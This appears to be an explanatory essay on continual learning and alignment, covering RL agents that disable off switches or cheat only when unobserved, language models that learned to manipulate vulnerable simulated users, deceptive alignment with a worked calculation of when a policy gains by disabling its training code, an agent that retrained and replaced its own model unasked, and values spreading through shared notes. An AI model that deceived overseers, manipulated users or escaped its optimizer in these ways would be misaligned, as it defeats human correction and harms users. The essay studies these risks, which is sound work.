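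The next experiment simulated a news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing a user an article increased their interest in that type, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved prediction accuracy sooner, changed the audience faster and changed users' interests more. The extra shift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. Context swapping didn't help, probably because the copies of the audience became too different to need the same recommendations.

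The simulation is crude, and its designers built the shifts in, so it provides little evidence about how much real recommenders change people. The small tests provide better evidence for a narrower claim, that the inner update rule can ignore later effects while the combined system, including the outer loop, responds to them. An engineer who read only the inner rule would therefore misjudge the system she was running.

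The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names two main challenges when data change. One is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stops following human intentions in new circumstances. The other is auto-induced shift, which the survey defines as a shift that a system brings about in pursuit of reward. The original term also covered shifts that a system causes without pursuing reward. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a proposal by Carroll and colleagues that a recommender system should estimate how its recommendations change users' preferences and avoid undesirable changes.

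Language models have since shown a related effect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The models were thus rewarded for influencing the feedback that trained them. The finding doesn't establish whether they were aiming for better ratings or had only acquired habits that earned them.

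### Learners whose actions a supervisor overrides

A supervisor who replaces an agent's action with a safer one also changes what the agent learns from. If the agent finds ways to avoid these interventions, it affects which corrections reach its weights. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines whether common learning algorithms would lead agents to avoid them.

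How a learning algorithm responds to overrides depends on how it values what comes next. Q-learning values the next situation as if the agent will take the best available action there. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of one particular next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions: virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, while empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including any override. Evolution strategies ignore individual steps, try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

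Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a game where the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. The results were the same in all 100 runs, and the average rewards in the last column follow from the payoffs.

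| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the job | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa keep getting caught because they attribute the −3 penalty to aborting, the action that took place, and never to the attempted exploit. Empirical Sarsa learns that it does badly in reality, so it stays in the simulation. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well when the supervisor checks and cheats otherwise, which earns more than the 1.8 an honest policy would average. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable, even though they earn less, because their open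 cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

The same split appeared in two grid games. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, and the other two algorithms left it alone. In the other game, drinking a bottle of whisky earned a small reward but made the agent's later moves erratic. The two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, because they did not account for the damage to their later actions, just as they had not accounted for interruptions.

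The objective that an algorithm converges to explains its response to overrides better than whether it learns from its current policy's behaviour or about some other policy. Earlier researchers had suspected the second explanation, but Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy and still ignores overrides.

The policy that cheats only in reality is little more than a list of three choices and has no model of the supervisor, although it looks deceptive. The search over policies found it because influencing its own updates is rewarded. It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models, which usually learn by other methods. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* suggests that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a model's attempts to get round an override if the model never makes any.

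### A model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a model influence over its own updates on purpose. Their method, SEAL, has the model write a "self-edit", which can be a set of study notes or a choice of training settings, and then trains the model on it. An inner loop changes the model, and an outer loop teaches it to write self-edits that lead to better changes. For a passage of text, one round works as follows:

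1. The model reads the passage and writes several sets of notes on what it implies.
2. In the inner loop, training code fine-tunes a copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. In the outer loop, the training code picks the notes whose copy did best and trains the original model to write more like them.

How useful a set of notes is depends on the weights of the model that wrote it, because a fact the model already knows adds nothing. Notes that worked for an earlier snapshot may therefore be a poor guide to what will work for the current one, so Zweiger and colleagues always generate and score the notes with the current model.

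The first experiment used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, where a few examples show how to transform a grid. Each self-edit specified how to vary the examples, such as by rotating or flipping them, and how to train on them, including the learning rate and the number of passes. After the outer loop had trained it on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40, 72.5% led to the right answer, compared with 20% before the outer-loop training. When given the examples without any training, the model solved none of the puzzles. The best settings that people had found solved all of them, because the team had chosen puzzles that this model could solve with good settings.

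In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned facts from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. The outer loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passages, both after training on one passage at a time and after training on 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
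| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Learning to write notes added 7.3 points on single passages, which brought a fairly small model's notes level with those from the much larger GPT-4.1. With 200 passages, the trained model's notes were 4.4 points ahead of GPT-4.1's, although the outer loop had scored notes only on single passages. When the team updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. Scoring is also slow, since each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test.

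SEAL is designed to reward the model's influence on its own weights, but that does not mean the model aims to change itself. In the SQuAD experiment, the model is told only to list implications of a text, and it can do so without representing the training that follows.

People also control most of the process. They choose the passages, the questions and the reward, and as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, the model supplies data and settings to a fixed update operator. Zweiger and colleagues mention that a separate teacher model could write the notes, in which case the model being updated would have no influence over what it trains on. They also suggest letting the model write its own test questions, so that it could train on text that comes without any. The model would then influence the reward too, and could raise its score by writing easier questions.

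### A component that decides when to learn

In SEAL, the researchers decide when the model trains. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, want the system to make that decision itself. They argue that human experts now run the learning process for AI systems by collecting the data, designing the training stages and checking the results. By their account, Cursor's staff do part of this work for Composer when they revise its reward.

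Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observing and predicting, System B learns by acting, and System M controls both. System M receives a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or low energy, instead of processing images or words itself. It sends commands that connect or disconnect the other parts. It can switch learning on or off, select which experience to learn from, or replay old episodes from memory. They compare this replay to sleep, when the brain shuts out most sensory input and goes over recent events.

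A help desk agent could use a very simple version. Suppose System A predicts each rating, and System M allows an update only if the prediction is wrong by more than 0.3. For a refund, System A predicts 0.9. If the customer gives 1, the error is 0.1 and the weights don't change. If the customer gives 0, the error is 0.9 and the update runs. System M's rule never changes, but System A's predictions depend on earlier learning, so what the agent has learned affects when it learns next. An agent that kept to replies with predictable ratings could almost stop learning.

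Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M stay fixed throughout an agent's life. A slower outer loop, modelled on evolution, would design it. A set of parameters, like a genome, would specify System M and the starting states of Systems A and B. The agent would then live and learn, a fitness function written by people would score its whole life, and the outer loop would adjust the parameters for the next generation. They acknowledge the objection that people acquire new ways of learning, for instance at school, and reply that a fixed System M could support this by directing attention to teachers and to imagined situations.

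Krueger and colleagues' tests help to explain a possible drawback of the outer loop. Because it scores an agent over its whole life, it can reward the agent for changing its surroundings early in ways that raise its score later, even if the agent's moment-to-moment learning ignores such effects. This would be welcome in a household robot that learns to keep its workspace tidy, but in a system that learns from people's reactions, the outer loop could favour agents that make people easier to please.

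This is a proposed design, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. One obstacle is that each complete life gives the outer loop a single data point, and the search might need millions. They also expect more autonomous systems to be harder to keep to their intended goals, and suggest that people may need to be able to audit and constrain System M.

### Which policies share in control

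Frankfurt's driver controls a coasting car because he notices where it is going and can correct its course. By the same standard, a policy shares control over its own formation only if its contribution to an update depends on where the updates are taking it and it can correct them.

The single-logit help desk does not steer its own development. Its replies affect every later weight, but it would give the same replies if they affected none. Neither does the model that trains on its own output, because its updates can reinforce its mistakes but are not designed to correct them. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, some learners acted as if they were investing in their own future because the outer loop selected them for doing so. Evolution strategies likewise selected the policy that cheated only in reality. In both cases, the combined system responded to the later effects, but no single policy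 steered its own development.

Williams and Carroll's manipulative models affected the ratings that trained them, which is a more worrying kind of influence. But a habit of extracting good ratings would shape the weights whether or not the model considered its future weights. Their result shows a policy earning reward through manipulation, and further evidence would be needed to show that it was deliberately influencing what training would turn it into.

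SEAL gives the policy limited influence over its own updates. The model determines what each lesson contains, and it learned its way of writing lessons through their effect on the model that studied them. But it gets no information about whether a particular lesson worked. The outer loop makes the corrections, so once that loop stops, the model will keep writing the same sort of lessons even if they begin to do harm. Under Dupoux and colleagues' proposal, an agent could have more influence over what it learns, because System B can seek out experience that reduces System A's errors. It would have no influence over the rule that turns learning on and off, which the outer loop and the people who write the fitness function would control.

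A coding agent that keeps its own project notes meets the standard more fully than any of these, although it changes only its memory, not its weights. It can save a warning to help itself in a later session, then rewrite the warning if it finds in that session that it was wrong. The agent therefore represents the effect, acts to bring it about and can correct the result.

Policies can sometimes influence weights as well. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that a coding agent with a routine maintenance task had retrained and replaced its own underlying model without being asked. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions documented cases of language models trying to influence other models' training data while playing a character that valued its own survival or replication.

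## Whether policy and optimizer can still have different goals

A coding agent that revises its own notes partly shapes how it will behave later. How it revises them depends on what it is trying to achieve, which may differ from what its optimizer rewards. In a system that is frozen after training, such a difference can stay hidden until training is over. If training never ends, any such difference might eventually lower the reward, and further updates might then remove it.

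### A trained goal and a learned goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors call the process that trains a model the base optimizer. The base objective is the score this process optimizes. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that runs its own search, for example by comparing several plans before acting, and its mesa-objective is the standard by which it ranks them. Programmers choose the base objective, but they don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good scores during training.

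Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Most of the help desk's troubles so far have been outer failures, because customers' ratings reward refunds that the shop can't afford. An inner failure could occur in a more capable agent that plans its replies and has learned to aim for short conversations, because satisfied customers usually stop writing. If it finds that baffling people also makes them stop, it may start to baffle them, even though its ratings will fall. The single-logit agent can't fail this way, because it runs no search and has no objective of its own.

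Hubinger and his co-authors illustrate the problem with an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score. If the doors later turn blue and other objects are red, the second agent will skilfully find its way to a red object instead of the door. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, meaning that its goal fits the base objective on past training data but not on all possible future data. They count further training as future data, so their definition already covers agents that keep training.

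They also give a simple model of why training would produce a policy that searches at all. Let P be the total effort the base optimizer can spend, N the number of different kinds of task, x the amount of search the policy does on each task, and f(x) what it costs the base optimizer to produce a policy that can search that much. The effort that goes into each task is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With 4 kinds of task, the best x is 2, and most of the effort goes into ready-made habits. With 20 kinds, the best x is 10, and all the effort goes into the ability to search. A live assistant that meets new problems every day is more like the second case, whether or not its optimizer is still running.

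"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is openly speculative. It reports no known case of a dangerous mesa-optimizer and notes that there was no precise test for whether a network runs an internal search. It predicts that memory lasting from one episode to the next would make learned search more likely, but calls such memory "completely hypothetical". Commercial assistants now have memory of this kind in the form of text.

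### Hubinger's argument about online learning

Hubinger later argued that online learning hardly changes this analysis:

1. At step t, an online learner is in the same position as a system that has trained on all the earlier steps and is then deployed for step t.
2. A mismatch between the two objectives is therefore as likely as it would be after ordinary training of the same length.
3. Later correction doesn't help if the act at step t is unrecoverable.

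He concludes that online learning doesn't solve inner alignment. If anything, he thinks it is more dangerous than ordinary training, because developers usually train models in a sandbox (an isolated environment), while an online learner acts on the world as it learns.

The first premise is correct for any single action, since the help desk's reply to ticket 41 is the same whether the shop calls the first 40 tickets training or use. But the premise is about two systems with the same experience. Live experience usually differs from what a developer would have chosen, and the policy's own actions now help determine it.

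Suppose the maze has a fork, with a red door at the end of one corridor and a blue door at the end of the other. An agent that seeks red things takes the first corridor every time and earns the full reward. However long it trains, its data will never distinguish its goal from the intended one, and the mismatch will appear only when somebody leaves a red box in the maze. A developer could have exposed it sooner by closing the first corridor. Live use can also help, because it produces situations that no developer thought to include. If someone repaints all the doors blue, the online learner gets a correction that a frozen agent would not.

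The second premise covers how likely a mismatch is at one moment, but not how long it lasts. After the buttons were swapped, the online learner took 53 presses to adapt, and about 27 of them were wrong. A frozen policy would have made about 48 wrong presses in the same period and continued at that rate. Two systems can therefore be equally likely to have a mismatch at the moment of the swap and still make very different numbers of wrong presses.

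One reason to think most errors are recoverable is that developers could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaves in a new situation, instead of only editing its system prompt. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this faster correction as a possible benefit of continual learning. But a method that teaches an agent new skills well may not correct its goals equally well. *Low stakes alignment* treats the case where no small number of decisions matters much as a separate problem, easier than alignment as a whole but still worth solving. There, correcting the system as it acts can solve much of the problem, and the main difficulty is finding a good objective.

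The third premise matters when a few decisions can do great harm. If the help desk wrongly grants 27 refunds of $50, the shop loses $1,350 and can carry on. But an agent with permission to delete customer records and their backups can do great harm with a single mistake. An error can also make later errors harder to correct, as when the clerk's mistyped reward left the agent almost unaffected by later penalties.

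A low error rate gives little assurance here if the errors aren't random. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that even a policy guaranteed to make very few errors could make one at a crucial moment. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 decisions, one of them critical, and errs once. If the error is random, the chance that it affects the critical decision is 1 in 10,000. If the policy instead waits for the critical decision and errs then, its error rate is the same, but the critical decision is certain to be wrong.

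Corrections don't always improve the policy's goal, either. Hubinger and his co-authors note that an update after a detected failure could instead make the policy better at planning, so that it no longer makes mistakes that anyone can detect. His argument therefore shows that constant updating doesn't rule out disaster, though updating can still make ordinary mistakes much rarer.

### A policy that expects further updates

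Hubinger claims that nothing changes, except that a policy may act differently if it knows its updates will continue.

The exception is deceptive alignment, in which a policy with a different goal behaves as the base objective requires so that training won't change that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The policy's goal must extend beyond the next update, the policy must understand what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

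In the paper's example, a robot runs through a small grid five times. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B while updates are still running, the next update permanently changes its goal to A. The table extends the example to updates that never stop.

| Robot's plan | Visits to B if updates stop after run 2 | Visits to B if updates never stop |
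|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | 1 | 1 |
| Go to A twice, then to B | 3 | 1 |

Pretending helps the robot in the first case but not in the second, because there it can visit B only once, no matter when it goes. Endless training would therefore remove this motive for deception if the robot were sure that training would never end.

But the robot might be able to end the updates itself. Suppose that after run 2, with three runs left, it gets one chance to disable the training code, and that if it fails, it is modified before it ever reaches B. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, it yields 3q visits to B on average. Going to B at once yields one visit, so the attempt is better if q is above one third. With 1,000 runs left, it would be better at any q above 0.1%. A system that stays in service for years would therefore have more to gain from escaping its optimizer than one due to be retired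 next month.

The robot only has to expect the updates to end, and it could be mistaken. Hubinger adds that a policy might behave well for now because it expects a better opportunity later. Persistent memory could help it prepare by letting it work out the base objective over many sessions, faster than small weight updates change its goal. These arguments concern a hypothetical policy, and a bandit learner like the help desk's meets none of the three conditions.

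### Wentworth's dilemma

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks inner alignment problems depend on a gap between training and use. In his view, a mesa-optimizer appears because some information arrives only when the system acts, and the policy has to process it with parameters fixed earlier in training. He asks what would happen if a computer found the best parameters before every action, given everything that had happened so far.

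Full optimization removes a harmful inner optimizer unless it is part of the best solution to the objective. In that case, the objective itself favours the inner optimizer, so the failure is one of outer alignment.

The single-logit agent shows what full optimization would involve. Suppose it has tried each reply four times, and refunds earned three thumbs-up while explanations earned one. Wentworth first wrote the objective as the sum of each reward multiplied by the logarithm of the probability of the action that earned it:

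3 × log p + 1 × log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.75. Hubinger replied that the objective of reinforcement learning is expected total reward, and that the logarithm comes only from the method of calculating the slope. Refunds earned an average reward of 0.75 and explanations 0.25, so expected reward is highest at p = 1. Wentworth accepted the change, since his dilemma arises under either objective.

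One gradient step per action satisfies neither version. A single thumbs-up for a refund moves the agent from p = 0.5 to 0.56, well short of both 0.75 and 1. The step also uses only the latest rating and starts from the weights left by earlier steps. In a large network, a mesa-optimizer that formed months earlier would still be there after the step, with slight changes. TTT-Discover comes closer by taking 50 steps on one problem, but it also stops long before any guaranteed optimum.

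Wentworth agrees that full optimization would take too much computation in practice. But he argues that inner alignment can be solved in principle, whereas nobody knows how to write the right objective even with unlimited computing power, so he expects outer alignment to be the harder problem.

The maze is a difficult case for the dilemma because, after a thousand red doors, seeking doors and seeking red things have earned exactly the same reward, so even a perfect optimizer has no basis for selecting one over the other. Wentworth generally counts this sort of failure as outer misalignment, because the training data did not match the conditions of use. Hubinger counts it as inner misalignment if the policy has a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective, whatever the data were like. Both would still expect the red-seeking agent to walk past the blue door.

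A live learner can ask before it acts, which full optimization does not allow. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate models, acts only when they agree and otherwise requests feedback. If the set contained a door-seeker and a red-seeker, the system would stop at the first blue door, and the feedback would eliminate the red-seeker before it did anything wrong. This is guaranteed only if at least one candidate is harmless and as accurate as any other. Even then, a harmful candidate could keep the system from ever acting by always disagreeing.

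### A learner steered throughout its life

Hubinger and Wentworth both start from an optimizer that searches for a policy. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, instead describes a learning algorithm that programmers write themselves. The learner builds a model of the world, makes plans and acts. It runs without being reset, so all its experience belongs to a single training episode. A separate layer monitors the learner and sends it rewards. The learner tries to work out what predicts those rewards and makes that its goal.

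The programmers can't write the goal into the code, because the learner begins without concepts. If they want it to make paperclips, nothing in the program corresponds to a paperclip until the learner has formed that concept. They can only steer it as it learns, and at any given time they don't know exactly what its goal is.

In this design, the optimizer is part of the learner it changes, and the important boundary is between the learner and the source of its rewards. Inner alignment then means that the learner's current goals match the formula that calculates the rewards. The goals and the formula can differ even though training never ends and no process ever searched through alternative policies.

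Byrnes bases the picture on the human brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* credits him with recasting the whole brain as a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. According to *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, a summary of his later work, the cortex largely learns from scratch, while evolved mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem are the ultimate source of all human motivation. When someone tries a new food and loves it, her steering subsystem has given her a new goal, and she may make elaborate plans to eat it again.

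A person can also avoid being steered, as when she refuses a drug for fear of addiction because she understands that taking it would give her a goal she doesn't want now. Byrnes regards this as a typical inner alignment failure from the point of view of an imaginary designer who built the brain to make people want the drug. She avoids the drug deliberately, whereas the red-seeking agent at the fork only happened to avoid the experience that would have changed it.

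If the learner instead adopted the reward as its goal, the inner gap would close, but the outer one could widen. Byrnes compares such a learner to a hedonist and expects it to want to tamper with the reward signal. He would rather steer the learner towards wanting what its programmers intend.

A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that a misaligned learner of this kind would hurry to escape, since every reward might change its goals, and so might make a clumsy attempt while it was still weak. Byrnes hopes so but doesn't want to rely on it. By the time the learner understands the steering signals, it may be skilled enough to plan around them.

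### Evolution and a human lifetime

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) compares the base optimizer to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People pursue food, friendship and many other things that used to serve that end, and some decide not to have children. Natural selection has never stopped, so the comparison suggests that an optimizer can run indefinitely without making the goals of what it produces match its own criterion.

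The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks for a system that updates every few hours. Evolution needs a generation for each update, and a person makes nearly all her decisions between updates. Early humans also couldn't observe their genes, whereas a help desk agent can read its ratings. Hubinger and his co-authors themselves call the analogy evocative and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

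Learning within a lifetime is a closer match in speed. Byrnes thinks the human brain fits both pictures, because evolution searched for its design and the steering subsystem guides what it learns. Today's systems also mix the two. Composer's training code keeps rewriting the weights, as a search over policies does. A frozen language model that stores users' corrections in memory is more like the steered learner. It uses a fixed algorithm to form new aims from feedback, although that algorithm came from training rather than from a programmer.

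### Training on experience that nobody selected

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, covers how safety changes when language-model agents keep learning. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways agents' goals could change after release. According to the post, all three would probably be much more dangerous if people can't read the updates and nothing limits how far the updates can move an agent from the version developers tested.

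The first route is through the data. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever job it has, and that job may reward bad behaviour. Similarly, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation.

On this route, the optimizer's objective changes first. Success at the job replaces the developers' mixture of rewards, even if the update rule stays the same, and the policy's goal may then change to match. If it matches perfectly, the agent has no inner alignment problem, but it pursues an objective that its developers would not have chosen.

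The post's main evidence is its comparison with human workers. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. The experiment shows how easily a task can reward concealment, but not that the agent became deceptive elsewhere. The models that learned to manipulate simulated users for better ratings are stronger evidence that feedback can teach harmful behaviour, but they don't show that feedback gave the models a new goal.

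How far such behaviour spreads is hard to predict. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations, and the post notes that this has many unexpected triggers. One proposed safeguard is character training, which teaches a model stable traits and values. Developers could add a little of it before each new release in a loop like Cursor's. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* also describes a research aim that no existing method achieves, which is character training strong enough that even direct fine-tuning could not easily override it.

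### Reflection that reorders an agent's values

The second route does not require bad data. Richard Ngo calls it value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main example is the utilitarian, who starts from ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. This process can lead an agent to care about more beings, or to reach a conclusion that almost everyone would find appalling.

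Suppose the help desk agent has instructions to be kind to customers and to follow the shop's rules. The two conflict when a bereaved customer asks for a late refund. The agent reasons that the rules exist to serve customers, and it saves a note that kindness comes first. The policy's objective has now changed, but the optimizer's has not, because the shop hasn't changed its reward. The change is in a text file, where a manager can read and delete it. It would be much harder to find if the agent had stored it in its weights.

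*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives reasons besides conflicts between goals to expect such reflection. An agent may meet situations for which people have no clear preferences, or it may change its view of what exists. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. Similarly, an agent that values conscious welfare might decide that consciousness doesn't exist, and would then have to work out what it valued instead.

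Developers may also ask a model to reflect on its values. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. An agent with persistent memory can act on the conclusions of such reflection for months.

The post supports this route with arguments and human examples, but reports no experiment in which a deployed agent's values changed in this way. It also notes that several other researchers disagree about whether reflection triggers systematization. An agent that must question its subgoals to plan well might never question its highest goals.

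Someone looking for such a change could also mistake new knowledge for a new goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists, then stops. The robot's objective and the optimizer's objective never matched, and neither has changed. A continual learner is more likely than a frozen one to discover such a mistake, because it keeps learning facts.

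### Values that spread through shared memory

Suppose 20 help desk agents share one file of notes. If one saves the note about kindness, the other 19 will read it in their next sessions, without having met the bereaved customer or thought about the conflict. Copies of Claude Code that work on one task with the same CLAUDE.md file can already pass notes to each other this way. Habits can also spread through shared weights, since anything Composer learns from some users affects how it behaves with all of them.

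This third route changes the policies that receive the note and leaves the optimizer's objective alone. But the spread of notes can favour some values over others. Say the file holds 100 notes, one of which includes an instruction to keep it and pass it on. Each week the agents delete half of the ordinary notes and keep that one. After seven weeks, fewer than one ordinary note remains on average, and the note with the instruction makes up more than half of the file, although neither the shop nor the update rule rewarded keeping it.

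*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adopts a similar argument about values from Alex Mallen. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape later agents, so its values are especially likely to reach them. Mallen thinks most values of this kind are dangerous. The routes can also combine. An agent could pick up a bad habit from its job, turn it into a general goal through reflection and then pass that goal on.

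There is some evidence of spread, mostly through people. Adele Lopez describes chatbot characters called spiral personas, which persuade users to call them up in other chats, share the prompts that produce them and post their descriptions online. The models that tried to influence other models' training data while playing self-preserving characters also fit Mallen's argument. None of these cases shows a value passing directly from one deployed agent to another through shared memory.

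Storing the notes as text makes such spread easier to detect, but may also make it easier for an agent to copy itself. If everything the agent has learned is in a few files, it could start a new copy by duplicating them, without stealing the model's weights.

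## What a safety evaluation has to cover

An agent may pass all its safety tests in January and then pick up a new aim from shared notes in June. The tests could still have been sound, because the agent had not yet read the notes when it took them. Anyone evaluating a continual learner therefore has to decide which of four things to examine: a snapshot of the system, the update rule, the data and feedback the system will meet, or the combined system over a period of use.

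### Four objects and the claims they support

Suppose an evaluator freezes the help desk on Tuesday, sends it 1,000 refund requests that carry a fraud warning, and finds that it grants 100. She can claim that this snapshot, and every copy with the same weights and memory, grants about one such request in ten. The claim doesn't cover Wednesday's version. Testing each version separately wouldn't fully solve the problem, since two snapshots that are each safe can fail when an optimizer alternates between them.

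She could study the update rule instead. With a step size of 0.5 and rewards between −1 and 1, each update moves the logit by less than 0.5. An agent that grants one fraudulent request in ten has a logit of about −2.2 for those requests, so it needs at least five updates before it is as likely to grant one as to refuse it, whatever its customers do. This bound applies even to snapshots that don't exist yet. But it doesn't predict the direction of change, because the same rule makes the agent stricter under an auditor's penalties and more generous under customers' ratings. The bound also fails if a reward falls outside the range, as when the clerk typed 100.

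Some update rules support stronger claims. Suppose each update first shrinks the logit's distance from its tested value by a tenth, then moves the logit by at most 0.05. The distance can never exceed 0.5, because at that point the shrinkage cancels the largest possible move. For the fraud tickets, this limits the probability of a refund to about 15% after any number of updates. This is a simple contractive update rule. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, recommends such rules because they make long-run behaviour easier to predict. The limit applies to useful lessons too, so the agent could never learn to be much more generous even if the shop wanted it to.

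An evaluator can examine the data and feedback to find out which way the agent is likely to change. If fraudsters rate refunds highly and nobody penalises those refunds, she can predict that the optimizer will make the agent more likely to grant them. She can't tell from the ratings alone how the agent behaves now or how fast it will change. The mix of tickets also depends on the policy that was running when she measured it.

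Finally, she could run the combined system through many simulated months with the update rule on. This test is closest to what customers will encounter, but its results cover only the kinds of history she tries. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests varying the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It adds that simulated users can expose a risky pattern in the system, but their distress or dependence is not evidence of what would happen to real people.

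If 300 independent histories all end safely, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate for histories of that kind is below about 1%. A company that runs 10,000 separately learning copies could still have nearly 100 failures.

| Object | Example of a claim | What the claim supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | This version grants 10% of fraudulent requests | Predictions about exact copies on similar tickets | Behaviour after the next update |
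| Update rule | No update moves the logit by 0.5 or more | Limits on every future version, if the rewards stay in range | Which way the agent will change |
| Data and feedback | Nobody penalises fraudulent refunds | Predictions about which habits will grow | Present behaviour, and how the data will respond to the agent |
| Combined system over time | 300 simulated histories ended safely | Estimates for similar histories of similar length | Rare or longer histories, and real users who behave differently |

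"The help desk is safe" could mean any of these. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends tying each test result to the boundary of the tested system, the evidence, the containment measures and the assumptions behind it. For a continual learner, the assumptions should include whether learning was on during the test and how long the result is supposed to remain valid.

### Why tests of a snapshot expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the model lets a government institute test it and assume that the public will receive the same one.

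The post follows an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its tests and then learns for six months. It learns about software attacks from security researchers who ask legitimate questions. Users who object when it refuses a request usually have a good reason for asking, so it gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests and answer them more carefully than ordinary ones. The report on its original tests is then out of date, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

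These cases are hypothetical, and the post says that continual learning at scale hasn't reached frontier models. Its definition of continual learning excludes memory, because a system that looks up a stored fact still has the same weights. This makes the problem look more distant than it is, since text memories already change how deployed assistants behave.

Stephanie Chan makes a similar case in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk she has given at conferences and universities. She argues that the published safety reports for major models describe a static model at release, and that the tests behind them cost too much to repeat continually. The reinforcement learning that developers use to align models, which is a large part of their training, also costs too much to repeat continually. How serious this is depends on the number of models, how often they update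 and how large the updates are. In the February 2026 version of the talk, Chan says that forgetting has become less of a problem because large models have more capacity and developers can replay old training data. She still expects many current safety methods to be inadequate for models that keep learning.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the problem as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". Until now, developers have done safety training and testing after a model has gained its abilities, so no later learning could undo the work. The paper points out that data filtering also depends on this order. A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's initial training text, but a continual learner may meet the same material in use. If the material arrives in small pieces, a filter has less information to judge it by than when it can inspect a whole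 training set.

Long memories also make evaluation harder. Testers can write an artificial memory as large as the one an agent will build up over several months, but it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real one, such as a note from March that led to a decision in April and a correction in May.

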